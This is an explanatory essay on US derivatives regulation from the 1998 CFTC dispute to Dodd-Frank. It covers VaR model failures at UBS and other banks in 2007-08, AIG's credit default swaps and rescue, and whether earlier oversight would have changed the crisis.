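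The CFTC proposed no rule after the freeze ended, and Born left the government in June 1999. She later told the television programme *Frontline* that some of her opponents objected to regulation on principle and that others wanted to keep the big banks happy. Rubin told the official commission on the 2008 crisis that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the financial industry's opposition had been insurmountable. His account is consistent with his remarks in the April notes on the substance of the CFTC's position, and it suggests that legal certainty was not the only obstacle. Clinton said in 2010 that he had been wrong to take his advisers' advice.

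### The 1999 report and the 2000 Act

The promised study appeared in November 1999. Summers, by then Treasury secretary, signed it with Greenspan, Levitt and Born's successor, William Rainer, so the CFTC now agreed with the agencies that had opposed it. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) found "no compelling evidence of problems involving bilateral swap agreements" that would justify regulation under the act. It recommended excluding most financial swaps between large parties from the act, which goes further than exempting them because the CFTC can later change the terms of an exemption.

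The Working Group did accept that clearing houses, which concentrate risk, needed a regulator. It also repeated its request for more information about the unregulated affiliates of securities firms, although Greenspan declined to endorse that request and deferred to the agencies concerned. The Working Group proposed only continued monitoring for the few dealers that belonged to insurers, finance companies or energy companies. Their share of the market was small, and the 25 largest dealers in 1998 were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates. AIG, the insurance group that the government rescued in 2008, owned one of the dealers that would only be monitored.

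Congress largely followed the report in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed in December 2000, again inside an omnibus spending bill. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, describes the act as having codified the unregulated status of certain derivatives. These are the main changes for swaps between large parties:

| Issue | 1993 exemption | 1999 recommendation | 2000 Act |
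|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised financial swaps | Not exempt | Exclude | Excluded |
| Electronic trading | Not on systems open to all members | Exclude if parties trade for themselves | Excluded on similar terms |
| Clearing | Needed separate permission | Allow, with a regulator | Allowed, with a regulator, but not required |
| CFTC's power over fraud in financial swaps | Kept | Remove for excluded swaps | Removed for excluded swaps |
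| Oil, gas and metals | Some exemptions, on conditions | No exclusion; CFTC may exempt | Mostly free of regulation, with limited powers over fraud and manipulation |
| State gambling laws | Could not void exempt swaps | Should not void excluded swaps | Cannot void excluded swaps |

The act went further on energy and metals than the Working Group had advised. The group's report had warned that supplies of these commodities are finite and that traders had tried to corner some metals before. The act let the SEC pursue fraud in swaps linked to securities, including many credit default swaps, but barred the agency from requiring dealers to register those swaps or writing rules to prevent fraud in them. Bank supervisors could still examine the banks that dealt in swaps.

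Dealers gained the certainty they had asked for, since a losing party could no longer get out of an excluded swap by claiming it was a future. No agency gained the power to require reports on the whole market, or to set margin or capital for every dealer in it. The Working Group had acknowledged that regulation might become necessary as the market changed. John Williams, an economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, summarised the draft report for a colleague in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* (Williams, 1999) and noted that the question of who would then regulate the market was "left open".

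## What the models said in 2007 and 2008, and how much they explain

In the second week of August 2007, a Goldman Sachs fund that traded shares by computer lost roughly 30% of its value, according to the Worcester Business Journal's *Stocks stabilize as facts get out*. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The remark drew ridicule because such a week is practically impossible under a normal distribution. The VaR models that banks used for their own trading also went wrong that summer, though less severely and not at every bank.

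### How unlikely is 25 sigma?

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a normal distribution, a loss of 25 sigma or more should happen on one day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Commentators had been quoting once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues suggested winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row as a better comparison.

They dismissed fat tails as a defence, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But a fat tail can move it much further than that. On a Student-t curve with four degrees of freedom, a 25-sigma day comes about once in 2,100 years, which is rare but imaginable. Several in a row are harder to explain. If the days are independent, two in a row should happen only about once in a billion years, even on this curve. More likely, the fund's sigma was several times too small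 for the markets of that week.

In 1997, Taleb used large losses as evidence against the normal curve. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares this to measuring a table with a ruler. If the ruler gives an absurd length, we learn more about the ruler than about the table.

Viniar's figure may also have been too high. Salmon (2007), in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected that markets had been volatile, but not as volatile as the figure implied. *WARNING* (2010) puts a comparable strategy's loss of about 25% over three days at 7 sigma, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006.

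Goldman Sachs (2007) blamed an increase in overlapping trades, along with a surge in volatility and rising correlations. Overlapping trades meant that too many funds held the same positions, a problem that LTCM had faced in 1998 and that past prices don't reveal.

### Exceptions at eight banks

The fund belonged to Goldman's asset management business, so its losses are weak evidence about the VaR that Goldman reported for its own trading. That VaR was more reliable than most. The table combines counts from Jorion's *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009) and *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), the risk-software firm Northstar's study of regulatory filings.

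| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions expected in a year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2 or 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 or 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2 or 3 | 0 | 14 |
| UBS | 99% | 2 or 3 | 0 | 29 |

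In 2008 Credit Suisse had 25 exceptions, Morgan Stanley 18, Goldman 13, JPMorgan 3 and Bank of America 2.

The VaR exceptions came too late to serve as a warning. UBS had none in the first half of 2007, 16 in the third quarter and 13 in the fourth. These were its first since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. The Basel test would have kept UBS in the green zone until the market for its mortgage securities had already seized up. Merrill Lynch admitted in autumn 2007 that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

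Before the crisis the models had instead overstated risk. Between 2002 and 2006, seven of these firms reported a total of 12 exceptions, when accurate models would have produced 141. Northstar's analysts suspected that some managers saw exceptions as bad and didn't mind having too few. A bank might also overstate its VaR slightly to avoid a higher capital multiplier.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses better data, the daily VaR and trading results that five large US banks gave the Federal Reserve. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the 99% VaR, partly because the banks counted fees and interest in their results but not in their forecasts. From June 2007 on, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on about 5% and 10% of days at the other two. At the two worst banks, average VaR was less than a third of the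 loss that the bank exceeded on one day in a hundred.

A GARCH forecast built only from each bank's past trading results did better. It still had too many exceptions during the crisis, but they did not cluster. Berkowitz and O'Brien had reported much the same about the turmoil of 1998, so large banks were still using models that adjusted slowly about five years after the problem was identified in a published study.

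Jorion noted that the bank with the most exceptions in each category of his table, Bear Stearns or UBS, also suffered the most devastating losses. His table left out Lehman Brothers, which had 4 exceptions in 2007 against an expected 13 and went bankrupt in September 2008. Another Risk.net article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail. A bank that doubles all its positions doubles both its VaR and its losses, so its number of exceptions stays the same. Counting exceptions therefore tests the model but doesn't show whether the bank is taking too much risk.

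### UBS and the positions with no VaR

UBS, then the largest Swiss bank, lost more on US mortgages than most of its rivals. Its regulator made it investigate itself, and in April 2008 the bank published a summary of its findings for shareholders. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the findings and put the bank's write-downs for 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8 billion.

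About half of this came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create one, a bank pools bonds that are claims on home loans and sells claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses. The top layer, called super senior, loses money only when losses have used up all the layers below it. Super seniors carried the highest credit rating, AAA, and paid so little interest that outside investors were reluctant to buy them.

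UBS's CDO desk kept the super-senior bonds it made. The desk could borrow from the rest of the bank at a low rate, so even a small yield left a profit if it held enough of the bonds. By the summer of 2007 it held $50 billion of them. Extracts in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* show that it had bought $20.8 billion of these from other banks.

UBS bought protection on the largest group of these positions, but only against losses up to 2–4% of their value, and sometimes a little more. Statistical analyses of past price movements had indicated that this was enough. If the desk held $1 billion of super seniors with protection on the first 3%, the protection would fully cover a 2% fall in their value. A 30% fall would cause a loss of $300 million, of which the protection would cover only $30 million.

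The desk treated such a position as fully hedged, and the bank's risk systems netted it to zero. In the commission's words, staff viewed the super seniors as "VaR neutral", so the positions dropped out of the main internal risk reports. UBS also calculated VaR as if AAA mortgage securities were AAA corporate bonds, an error that would have hidden most of the risk even without the netting. A company with that rating usually weakens over years, but a CDO can lose its lower layers quickly, and every further loss then falls on the top layer.

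UBS had bought full insurance on other super seniors from specialist bond insurers. It relied mainly on its own ratings of these firms and did not account for an insurer being most likely to fail when the CDOs it has insured are collapsing.

By the end of 2007 the bank had written down $18.7 billion, half of it on super seniors. Thinly hedged positions accounted for about $5.9 billion (63%) of the super senior write-downs. By mid-2008 the write-downs on super seniors had reached $21.7 billion, more than 40% of their face value. A desk of 35 to 40 people caused about two-thirds of the 2007 write-downs, according to the finance magazine CFO.

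A better statistic would not have helped much if calculated from the same data. Stulz points out that the market index for AAA mortgage securities hardly moved at first and then fell sharply. In a flat series, the 99th-percentile loss (VaR) and the average loss on the worst 1% of days (expected shortfall) are both close to zero, so expected shortfall would have missed the risk too. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's VaR and stress tests both relied on data from five good years.

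Some people at UBS saw trouble coming. Its research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation entitled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" In February 2007 risk staff tried to add up the bank's subprime holdings, but left out the super seniors because the models assigned them no risk. In March a senior committee rejected a hard limit on the size of the balance sheet. In May, managers in the bond business expected growth that would need much higher VaR limits. The chairman and chief executive first saw a full account of the subprime positions on 6 August.

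The commission found no sign that anyone had knowingly taken these risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored them. Managers had trusted the controls and were still adding super seniors in the second quarter of 2007. But UBS had also rejected harsher model assumptions as unrealistic. The commission blamed no single factor and held that UBS had broken its legal duty to conduct its business properly.

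### Capital against losses

UBS held the super seniors in its trading book, so the 1996 market risk rule applied, and the commission confirmed that they required little capital.

A rough calculation indicates how little capital the positions required. If UBS had counted the whole $50 billion as unhedged AAA corporate bonds with a daily sigma of 0.05%, or $25 million, the one-day 99% VaR would have been $58 million and the ten-day VaR $184 million. Multiplying the ten-day VaR by three gives a capital requirement of $553 million, about a fortieth of the eventual write-down. The actual requirement was probably lower, since UBS counted many of the positions as hedged.

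In July 2009 the Basel Committee acknowledged that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been significantly higher than the minimum capital its market risk rules required. Four months earlier Adair Turner, chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, had recommended in the Turner Review that regulators raise trading-book capital several times over and reconsider their reliance on VaR.

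The rules for ordinary loans would not have protected UBS either. Under the simpler version of Basel II, a bank had to hold $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA securitised debt, or $800 million on $50 billion. That is more than the VaR rule would have required, but less than a twenty-fifth of the loss. Both rules failed because they relied on the AAA rating as an accurate measure of the risk. No plausible capital ratio would have covered a 40% loss. A ceiling on the face value of the positions would have limited the loss, but UBS had no such ceiling for most of its businesses.

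### How much of the crisis was VaR's fault?

VaR had little direct part in American lenders' bad mortgages, but its indirect connection to them is stronger. The commission observed that, at least towards the end of the boom, banks could keep turning mortgages into CDOs only while firms such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to hold the super seniors that nobody else wanted. A bank would have kept fewer of them if it had been required to hold substantial capital against them or report them to its directors as risky. VaR therefore helped to keep money flowing to subprime lenders in 2006 and 2007, though nobody has measured by how much.

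The credit rating agencies had an equal or larger part in this. Jorion explains that the agencies calculated how thick the lower layers of a CDO had to be from an estimate of how often borrowers would default together. They based that estimate on a period of rising house prices, so it was too low. Their statistical model was of the same general kind as VaR and also depended on calm data. Much of the fault therefore lies outside VaR, but there is a better case for blaming banks' trust in models of this type.

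Better use of old data might have been enough to anticipate the fall in US house prices. Jorion cites a 2008 study by Gunter Löffler, which found that standard models would have forecast a range that included the actual fall. He also cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who argued that large banks ran weak stress tests because they expected governments to rescue them. If Haldane is right, a more accurate VaR would have changed less than VaR's critics suppose, because the banks did not want to know their risks.

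Short-term funding explains more than VaR does about why particular firms collapsed. Investment banks paid for much of their trading by borrowing overnight against securities, and Stulz describes how limits on this borrowing contributed to Bear Stearns's failure in March 2008. VaR does not measure the risk that lenders will stop lending. It also assumes that a bank can sell its holdings quickly, but UBS lost $2 billion even on its reserve of supposedly liquid securities, which it had expected to be able to sell within a month.

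VaR's influence on leverage is harder to judge. Jorion thought that low volatility had led many institutions to enter 2007 with high leverage. The daily volatility of US shares averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006, and Adrian and Shin's figures suggest that a firm that keeps its VaR in line with its capital can borrow more when volatility is low. But O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaR at their five banks rose over months, and they doubted that such slow changes could have driven the rapid cycle of selling described by the theory of endogenous risk. Selling quickly would also have kept a bank's VaR from rising, so the slow rise is weaker evidence against such a cycle than it seems.

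UBS is the best evidence for Taleb's claim that a faulty instrument can be worse than none. The bank never used the size of its balance sheet to measure risk because it believed its more refined systems already did so. When its treasury proposed limits, it was asking managers to worry about assets that had almost no measured risk.

Goldman's managers used VaR differently, treating losses above it as a reason to ask questions. Late in 2006 the bank's mortgage desk lost more than its VaR for several days in a row. Jorion recounts how the bank investigated and then cut its exposure, which spared it much of what happened to its competitors. The VaR limits themselves did little. US Senate investigators later found that the same department exceeded three new limits in three weeks early in 2007, and that risk managers kept granting higher ones.

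### Jorion's unknown unknowns

Jorion, who had defended VaR against Taleb in 1997, conceded in April 2009 that the crisis had exposed "serious deficiencies in risk models". He sorted the failures using Donald Rumsfeld's categories and attributed losses from "known knowns" to bad luck. For example, a portfolio that moves half as much as the share market should have lost about 19% in 2008, when US shares lost 38%. Its managers could have known beforehand that such a loss was possible, because shares had fallen 43% in 1931.

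Known unknowns are weaknesses that a competent risk manager knows the model has. Jorion put most of the failures of 2007 in this category, including UBS's treatment of mortgage securities as corporate bonds. Another known unknown was the common practice of treating a bond and a credit default swap on the same borrower as a perfect match. In 2008 the prices of the two moved apart, and traders who thought they had no risk lost heavily.

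Jorion was especially critical of economic capital, which extends VaR to all of a bank's risks over a year. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank reported economic capital of €13,611 million at a 99.98% confidence level, meaning a loss it should exceed in only one year in 5,000. Jorion thought this figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG, which the US government later rescued, had used a similar model to report that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed.

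Jorion's unknown unknowns were the events that followed Lehman's bankruptcy. Governments suddenly restricted short-selling, which wrecked many hedges. The remaining large investment banks became commercial banks and cut their borrowing. A firm could not judge its own risk without also knowing its trading partners' partners. He argued that no bank could hold enough capital for such a crisis, and that the regulator then becomes the risk manager of last resort.

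This is fair to a trader who failed in 2006 to foresee a ban on short-selling, but too generous to the industry as a whole. In 1999 the President's Working Group had described contagion among lenders, and the 2001 response to the Basel Committee had warned that banks' own reactions could make a crisis worse, though nobody could have put a probability on either.

Jorion also pointed out that banks with similar tools fared very differently. Those that did well in 2007 had valued CDOs themselves, tested their assumptions about correlation and charged each business for the cash it might need in a crisis. Those that did badly had relied on ratings and applied their models strictly. Results differed because managers used the models differently, which counts against any simple claim that VaR caused the crisis.

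### Stressed VaR and the London Whale

The Basel Committee's first repair, in July 2009, added a second VaR to the capital charge. A bank now had to calculate what its current portfolio would lose if markets behaved as they had in a year of severe stress, such as 2007–08:

charge = max(yesterday's VaR, k × average VaR) + max(yesterday's stressed VaR, k × average stressed VaR)

Each multiplier *k* was at least 3. At that minimum, the charge for a bank with a steady VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $250 million rose from $300 million to $1,050 million. Because stressed VaR doesn't shrink in calm years, the rule also weakened the incentive to expand when markets were quiet.

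Stressed VaR would not have saved UBS. In 2006 the bank would have chosen 1998 or 2001 as its bad year, and its data for those years showed no falls in the price of super-senior CDOs. The Basel Committee seems to have recognised this, because it also took most securitised debt out of the VaR models and set fixed capital charges instead. The charge for a AAA-rated CDO of mortgage bonds was 3.2%, or $1.6 billion on UBS's $50 billion holding.

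Exceptions were again rare from 2009 to 2014, when six large banks reported 30 in total against 264 expected. New rules that took effect in 2013 at least made banks leave fees out of the trading results they used to test their models.

JPMorgan Chase came through the crisis with a reputation for careful risk management. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up a huge position in credit derivatives through a trader known as the London Whale. In January 2012 the position pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit for four days. At the end of that month the office adopted a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept buying, and the losses reached at least $6.2 billion that year.

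The bank's inquiry found that staff had run the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets. It also found that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which lowered the estimated volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and nearly doubled the VaR it had published for the first quarter. It reported only three exceptions for 2012, when 13 were expected, so investors who followed that count would have seen nothing wrong.

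The bank also calculated possible losses over a full year, for a charge on complex credit positions that the 2009 rules had introduced. According to the Senate's investigators, this calculation indicated early in 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as garbage.

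## Would derivatives oversight have changed 2008?

In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created, concluded that OTC derivatives "contributed significantly" to the crisis. Six of its ten members called the 2000 Act, which kept federal and state regulators out of most of the market, "a key turning point". The other four dissented. The 1998 defeat of the CFTC's concept release is harder to blame, because the release contained only questions.

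The release would have changed 2008 only if five things had happened. The CFTC would have had to turn its questions into rules, and those rules would have had to cover credit default swaps, require margin, reporting or clearing, and bind AIG, the insurer whose derivatives unit nearly brought it down. The rules would then have had to reduce the damage. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all five would have had about a 17% chance of happening. The 70% is only an illustration, and it is too high for some of the steps.

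### AIG's swaps and the rescue

AIG was an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets. A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps on a large scale. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, break down the $527 billion it had outstanding at the end of 2007:

| What the swaps insured | Notional amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion |
| Prime home mortgages | $149 billion |
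| Corporate debt and pools of corporate loans | $70 billion |
| CDOs backed by mortgages and other debts | $78 billion |

European banks bought most of the protection AIG sold on corporate loans and prime mortgages, mainly to reduce their required capital, and AIG lost very little on it. Swaps on CDOs made up 15% of the total but caused 98% of the $11.5 billion that AIG lost on credit default swaps in 2007. It lost another $28.6 billion in 2008. AIG had no offsetting positions that would gain if house prices fell. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy* (Lincoln, 2012), a chapter published by an advocacy group, reports that AIG's models put the chance of ever having to pay out on a swap at 0.15%.

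The models covered losses from defaults, but collateral calls drained AIG's cash. AIG did not have to pay for a default on any insured CDO until the last quarter of 2008, after the government had rescued it. It had posted no initial margin, but most of its contracts required it to post collateral once the insured securities had fallen far enough in value. For Goldman Sachs the threshold was 4% while AIG kept an AA rating, and for Société Générale it was 8%, so if the securities fell by 6%, only Goldman could demand collateral. But a downgrade of AIG could lower the threshold and let Société Générale demand collateral at once, even if the securities had not fallen any further.

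On Monday 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three large rating agencies downgraded AIG. McDonald and Paulson give the totals for the CDO swaps:

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
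| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

AIG was also losing cash through a business that did not involve derivatives. Its life insurance companies lent bonds to banks in return for cash, which the banks could reclaim at short notice. By the end of 2007 AIG had put 65% of this cash into securities that depended directly or indirectly on house prices and mortgage defaults. These securities were hard to sell in 2008. On 15 September alone AIG had to pay back $5.2 billion, and over the year it lost about $21 billion on securities lending.

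On 16 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took almost 80% of the company. The government eventually made $182.3 billion in assistance available, and at least $58 billion of it went to problems caused by securities lending.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned a small savings bank. The commission found that the agency had authority over AIG but "did not understand its responsibility to oversee the entire company" (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011). State regulators supervised the insurance subsidiaries, but the 2000 Act barred them from regulating the swaps.

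### From questions to rules

The first step was probably the weakest, given how many opponents the CFTC had. Even without the 1998 standstill, the agency would have faced a court fight over its jurisdiction. A more plausible alternative is that Congress never passed the 2000 Act. The older law would have remained, leaving it unclear which swaps were legal, and some regulator might have acted as the market grew.

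Anyone writing derivatives rules in 1999 would have been thinking mainly about interest rate and currency swaps. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC in 2008, told a House committee that credit default swaps had been too small a share of the market to notice in 1999. By Lincoln's figures, the credit default swap market grew from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion three years later. McDonald and Paulson date AIG's first swaps on mixed CDOs to 2003. A rule written in 1999 could have covered these swaps only if it was broad.

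Lynn Stout, a law professor, argued that no new rule was needed. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) traced the crisis "first and foremost" to the 2000 Act. The Act overrode an old common-law principle that let courts refuse to enforce a private bet on prices if neither party was hedging a real risk. *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (Stout, 2009) proposed restoring that principle, so that speculators would again need to use an exchange. Lincoln quotes Michael Greenberger, the former CFTC official who had also become a law professor, as writing that "almost no law applied to this market" after 2000.

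Stout was right that the Act mattered more for credit default swaps than for interest rate swaps, many of which the CFTC's 1993 exemption already protected. But her principle would have done less about AIG. Many of its customers owned the securities they were insuring, so their contracts were hedges that a court could have enforced.

State insurance law might have worked better than derivatives oversight. The commission argued that, if regulators had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold reserves and could not have promised collateral or sold protection to speculators. But in June 2000, six months before Congress passed the Act, New York's insurance department had advised that a credit default swap was not insurance if it paid the buyer regardless of any loss. State supervision did not guarantee safety either. McDonald and Paulson calculated that, without the rescue money,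 eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers, which were state-regulated, would have had negative capital at the end of 2008.

### Whether the rules would have bound AIG

The 1998 release contained little about the rules AIG would have needed. It barely covered reporting, had no section on margin, and raised clearing only as a voluntary option for dealers. AIG's CDO swaps were poorly suited to clearing anyway, because the underlying securities hardly traded and AIG spent months disputing their value with its customers.

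A US rule would also have had to reach a business that AIG ran largely from London. In 1999 the President's Working Group proposed no more than monitoring for derivatives dealers owned by insurers. The Office of Thrift Supervision could already examine the whole AIG group but made little use of that power. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority wrote of regulators in general that "they had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." This weakens the majority's own emphasis on the 2000 Act, because regulators who left existing powers unused might not have used new ones.

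### What margin and reporting could have done

If a rule had still required AIG to post initial margin of 10% on its $78 billion of CDO swaps, AIG would have had to set aside $7.8 billion. If tying up that money cost one percentage point a year, AIG would have paid $78 million a year, about a fifth of what its entire financial services division earned before tax in 2006. AIG would probably have sold fewer swaps or charged more for them.

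But regulators at the time would probably have let a model set the margin. With the daily sigma of 0.05% assumed earlier for UBS's top-rated bonds, a ten-day 99% VaR on $78 billion would have been $287 million, less than 1% of the collateral that AIG's customers were demanding by 16 September. A margin rule would have restrained AIG only if regulators had distrusted the models and the AAA ratings, which few did before 2007.

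Daily collateral with no thresholds would have made AIG pay for each fall in value as it happened. Much of the $8.6 billion jump in collateral demands over one weekend would have come due months earlier, when AIG could still borrow, and the payments would have revealed the problem sooner.

Reporting might have been the most useful requirement. AIG's 2006 annual report disclosed $483.6 billion of credit default swaps without any detail, and the company first told the public about its swaps on mixed CDOs in August 2007. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, officials thought risk had spread through the system when it had in fact become concentrated. A regulator with a record of every swap could have seen that one company had sold all this protection and bought almost none. The regulator might still not have objected in 2005, when house prices were rising and AIG's rating was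 near the top of the scale.

### How much damage the swaps did

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority described three ways in which OTC derivatives contributed to the crisis. First, credit default swaps reassured investors in mortgage securities and so kept money flowing into risky loans. AIG's history is a reason not to give this too much weight. At the end of 2005, AIG's derivatives unit decided to stop taking on more mortgage risk, though it still completed deals already under way. UBS and other banks kept making CDOs for more than a year afterwards and held the safest-rated layers themselves. Without AIG, the banks might have made fewer CDOs in 2004 and 2005, or held more of the losses.

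The second was the synthetic CDO, which sells credit default swaps on mortgage bonds instead of buying the bonds. Several synthetic CDOs can insure the same bond. If a $10 million bond becomes worthless and five of them have each insured it in full, investors lose $60 million instead of $10 million. The buyers of protection gain $50 million, so the system's net loss is still $10 million, but the sellers may be unable to pay. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, replied that losses on synthetic mortgage CDOs were small compared with those on ordinary mortgage assets, and that some large banks had used them to reduce their risk.

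The third was panic, because AIG's default would have hit its trading partners and nobody could see who owed what to whom in the rest of the market. *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) also gives derivatives a "central role" in the crisis. Gensler chaired the CFTC, which was about to gain authority over swaps, but he had also worked at the Treasury when it opposed Born.

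Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), accepted part of this. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, they listed the fear of contagion among their ten essential causes, citing AIG's swaps as an example, and blamed AIG's failure partly on ineffective supervision. But they concluded that derivatives other than credit derivatives had not contributed "in any meaningful way". They also asked how American deregulation could explain bank failures in Germany, Spain and Iceland, some of which happened under stricter rules.

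The fourth, Peter Wallison, thought the swaps mattered much less. His *Dissenting Statement* (Wallison, 2011) blamed US housing policy for about 27 million weak mortgages and described AIG as an outlier. He wrote that blaming credit default swaps because one company had mismanaged them was like blaming lending in general when a bank fails. He pointed out that Lehman had been a major derivatives dealer, yet the commission had found no sign that its unpaid obligations caused significant losses at any other firm.

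Lehman's bankruptcy is good evidence that ordinary swaps were not the main problem. Interest rate and currency swaps made up most of the market and caused few failures. But other dealers survived the bankruptcy partly because the government rescued AIG the next day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also found that the New York Fed was still trying to learn about Lehman's derivatives exposures a month before the bankruptcy, so officials could not have known beforehand that the losses would be modest.

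McDonald and Paulson estimate what an AIG default would have directly cost its swap customers. Six banks accounted for $10 billion of the unpaid collateral. The shortfall was 5.4% of shareholders' equity at Goldman Sachs and 7.6% at Société Générale, the most exposed of the six. These losses would not have bankrupted any of them, but to bring their assets back into line with their reduced equity, the six would have had to sell about $312 billion of assets in the worst week of the crisis. They would also have lost their protection against further falls.

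The evidence suggests that the 1998 release alone would have changed very little. A law that required initial margin, daily collateral and full reporting from about 2003 would probably have made AIG smaller and its trouble visible earlier, and might have made its rescue cheaper or unnecessary. Most of the crisis would still have happened, because the law would have left in place the bad mortgages, the banks' own CDO holdings, their overnight borrowing and AIG's securities lending.

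### What the officials of 1998 said later

On 23 October 2008 Greenspan testified to the House committee that also heard from Cox. The chairman, Henry Waxman, read out Greenspan's past statements against regulating derivatives and asked whether he had been wrong. "Partially," Greenspan answered, according to the U.S. Congress transcript. He said credit default swaps had "serious problems" but other derivatives were working well.

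Greenspan conceded more about the theory behind his position. He had presumed that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders, and he now told Waxman he had "found a flaw" in his view of how the world worked. He also blamed risk models whose data covered only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". He said capital requirements would have been much higher if the models had used data from periods of stress. In 1999 he had given a similar warning about relying on data from calm periods.

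Cox, who had not been in office in 1998, said he would have urged Congress to close the gap that the 2000 Act had left for credit default swaps. Levitt later accepted that freeing these swaps from regulation had contributed to the collapse. Summers told the commission that the framework for derivatives was "manifestly inadequate" by 2008, but maintained that he could not have foreseen how the market would change. Rubin had warned about derivatives in his 2003 memoir. Clinton said he had been wrong to accept that only sophisticated investors needed to worry, because large enough losses could affect everyone.

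These admissions, most of which Lincoln collects, are evidence that the 1998 arguments about market discipline were overstated. They are weak evidence about what a rule would have achieved, because the speakers had hindsight and reputations to repair. Greenspan's complaint about credit default swaps was also fairly narrow. He worried that contracts outstanding were about ten times as large as the debts they insured, which made them hard to settle after a default.

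### The Dodd-Frank Act and clearing houses

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which reversed most of the 2000 Act's treatment of swaps. It divided authority over swaps between the CFTC and the SEC, and went much further than the inquiry the CFTC had proposed in 1998.

| Subject | What the CFTC asked in 1998 | What Congress required in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | What should a clearing house have to do? | Clearing of most standardised swaps |
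| Trading | What conditions should apply to trading systems? | Exchanges or similar platforms for most cleared swaps |
| Margin | No separate group of questions | Margin on swaps that stay outside clearing houses |
| Capital | Do credit ratings already reassure customers? | Capital requirements for dealers |
| Reports | Who should keep or file them? | Reports on all swaps, including customised ones |

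Companies that use swaps to hedge ordinary business risks can avoid the clearing requirement, but a firm in AIG's position could not. It would have to post margin on any swaps too unusual to clear.

Clearing houses now handle roughly three-quarters of the world's interest rate derivatives. The best evidence for clearing comes from the crisis. When Lehman failed, the London Clearing House, which had cleared interest rate swaps since 1999, closed out a Lehman portfolio with a notional value of about $9 trillion. It used only part of the margin Lehman had posted, and no other member lost money.

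Reporting came more slowly, with the SEC's rule for swaps linked to individual shares and bonds taking effect only in November 2021. Archegos, a family investment firm, had collapsed that March after using such swaps to build huge positions in a few companies' shares. Its banks lost more than $10 billion in total. Each had seen only its own dealings with the firm, as LTCM's lenders had in 1998.

Clearing reduces exposure when obligations run in a circle. If bank A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million and C owes A $10 million, a clearing house can cancel all three debts. But clearing can increase exposure when banks clear only some of their contracts. Suppose A owes B $100 million on interest rate swaps and B owes A $90 million on credit default swaps. If the two banks net everything, only $10 million is at risk. If they clear the interest rate swaps alone, A owes the clearing house $100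 million and B still owes A $90 million, before any collateral.

A clearing house also concentrates risk. If a member defaults and its margin runs out, the clearing house uses that member's contribution to a shared default fund, then some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. In September 2018 a single Norwegian trader in electricity contracts defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden, and the loss used up about two-thirds of the default fund, which members had to refill within days. If a clearing house for interest rate swaps ran out of money, nearly every large bank would be among its creditors.

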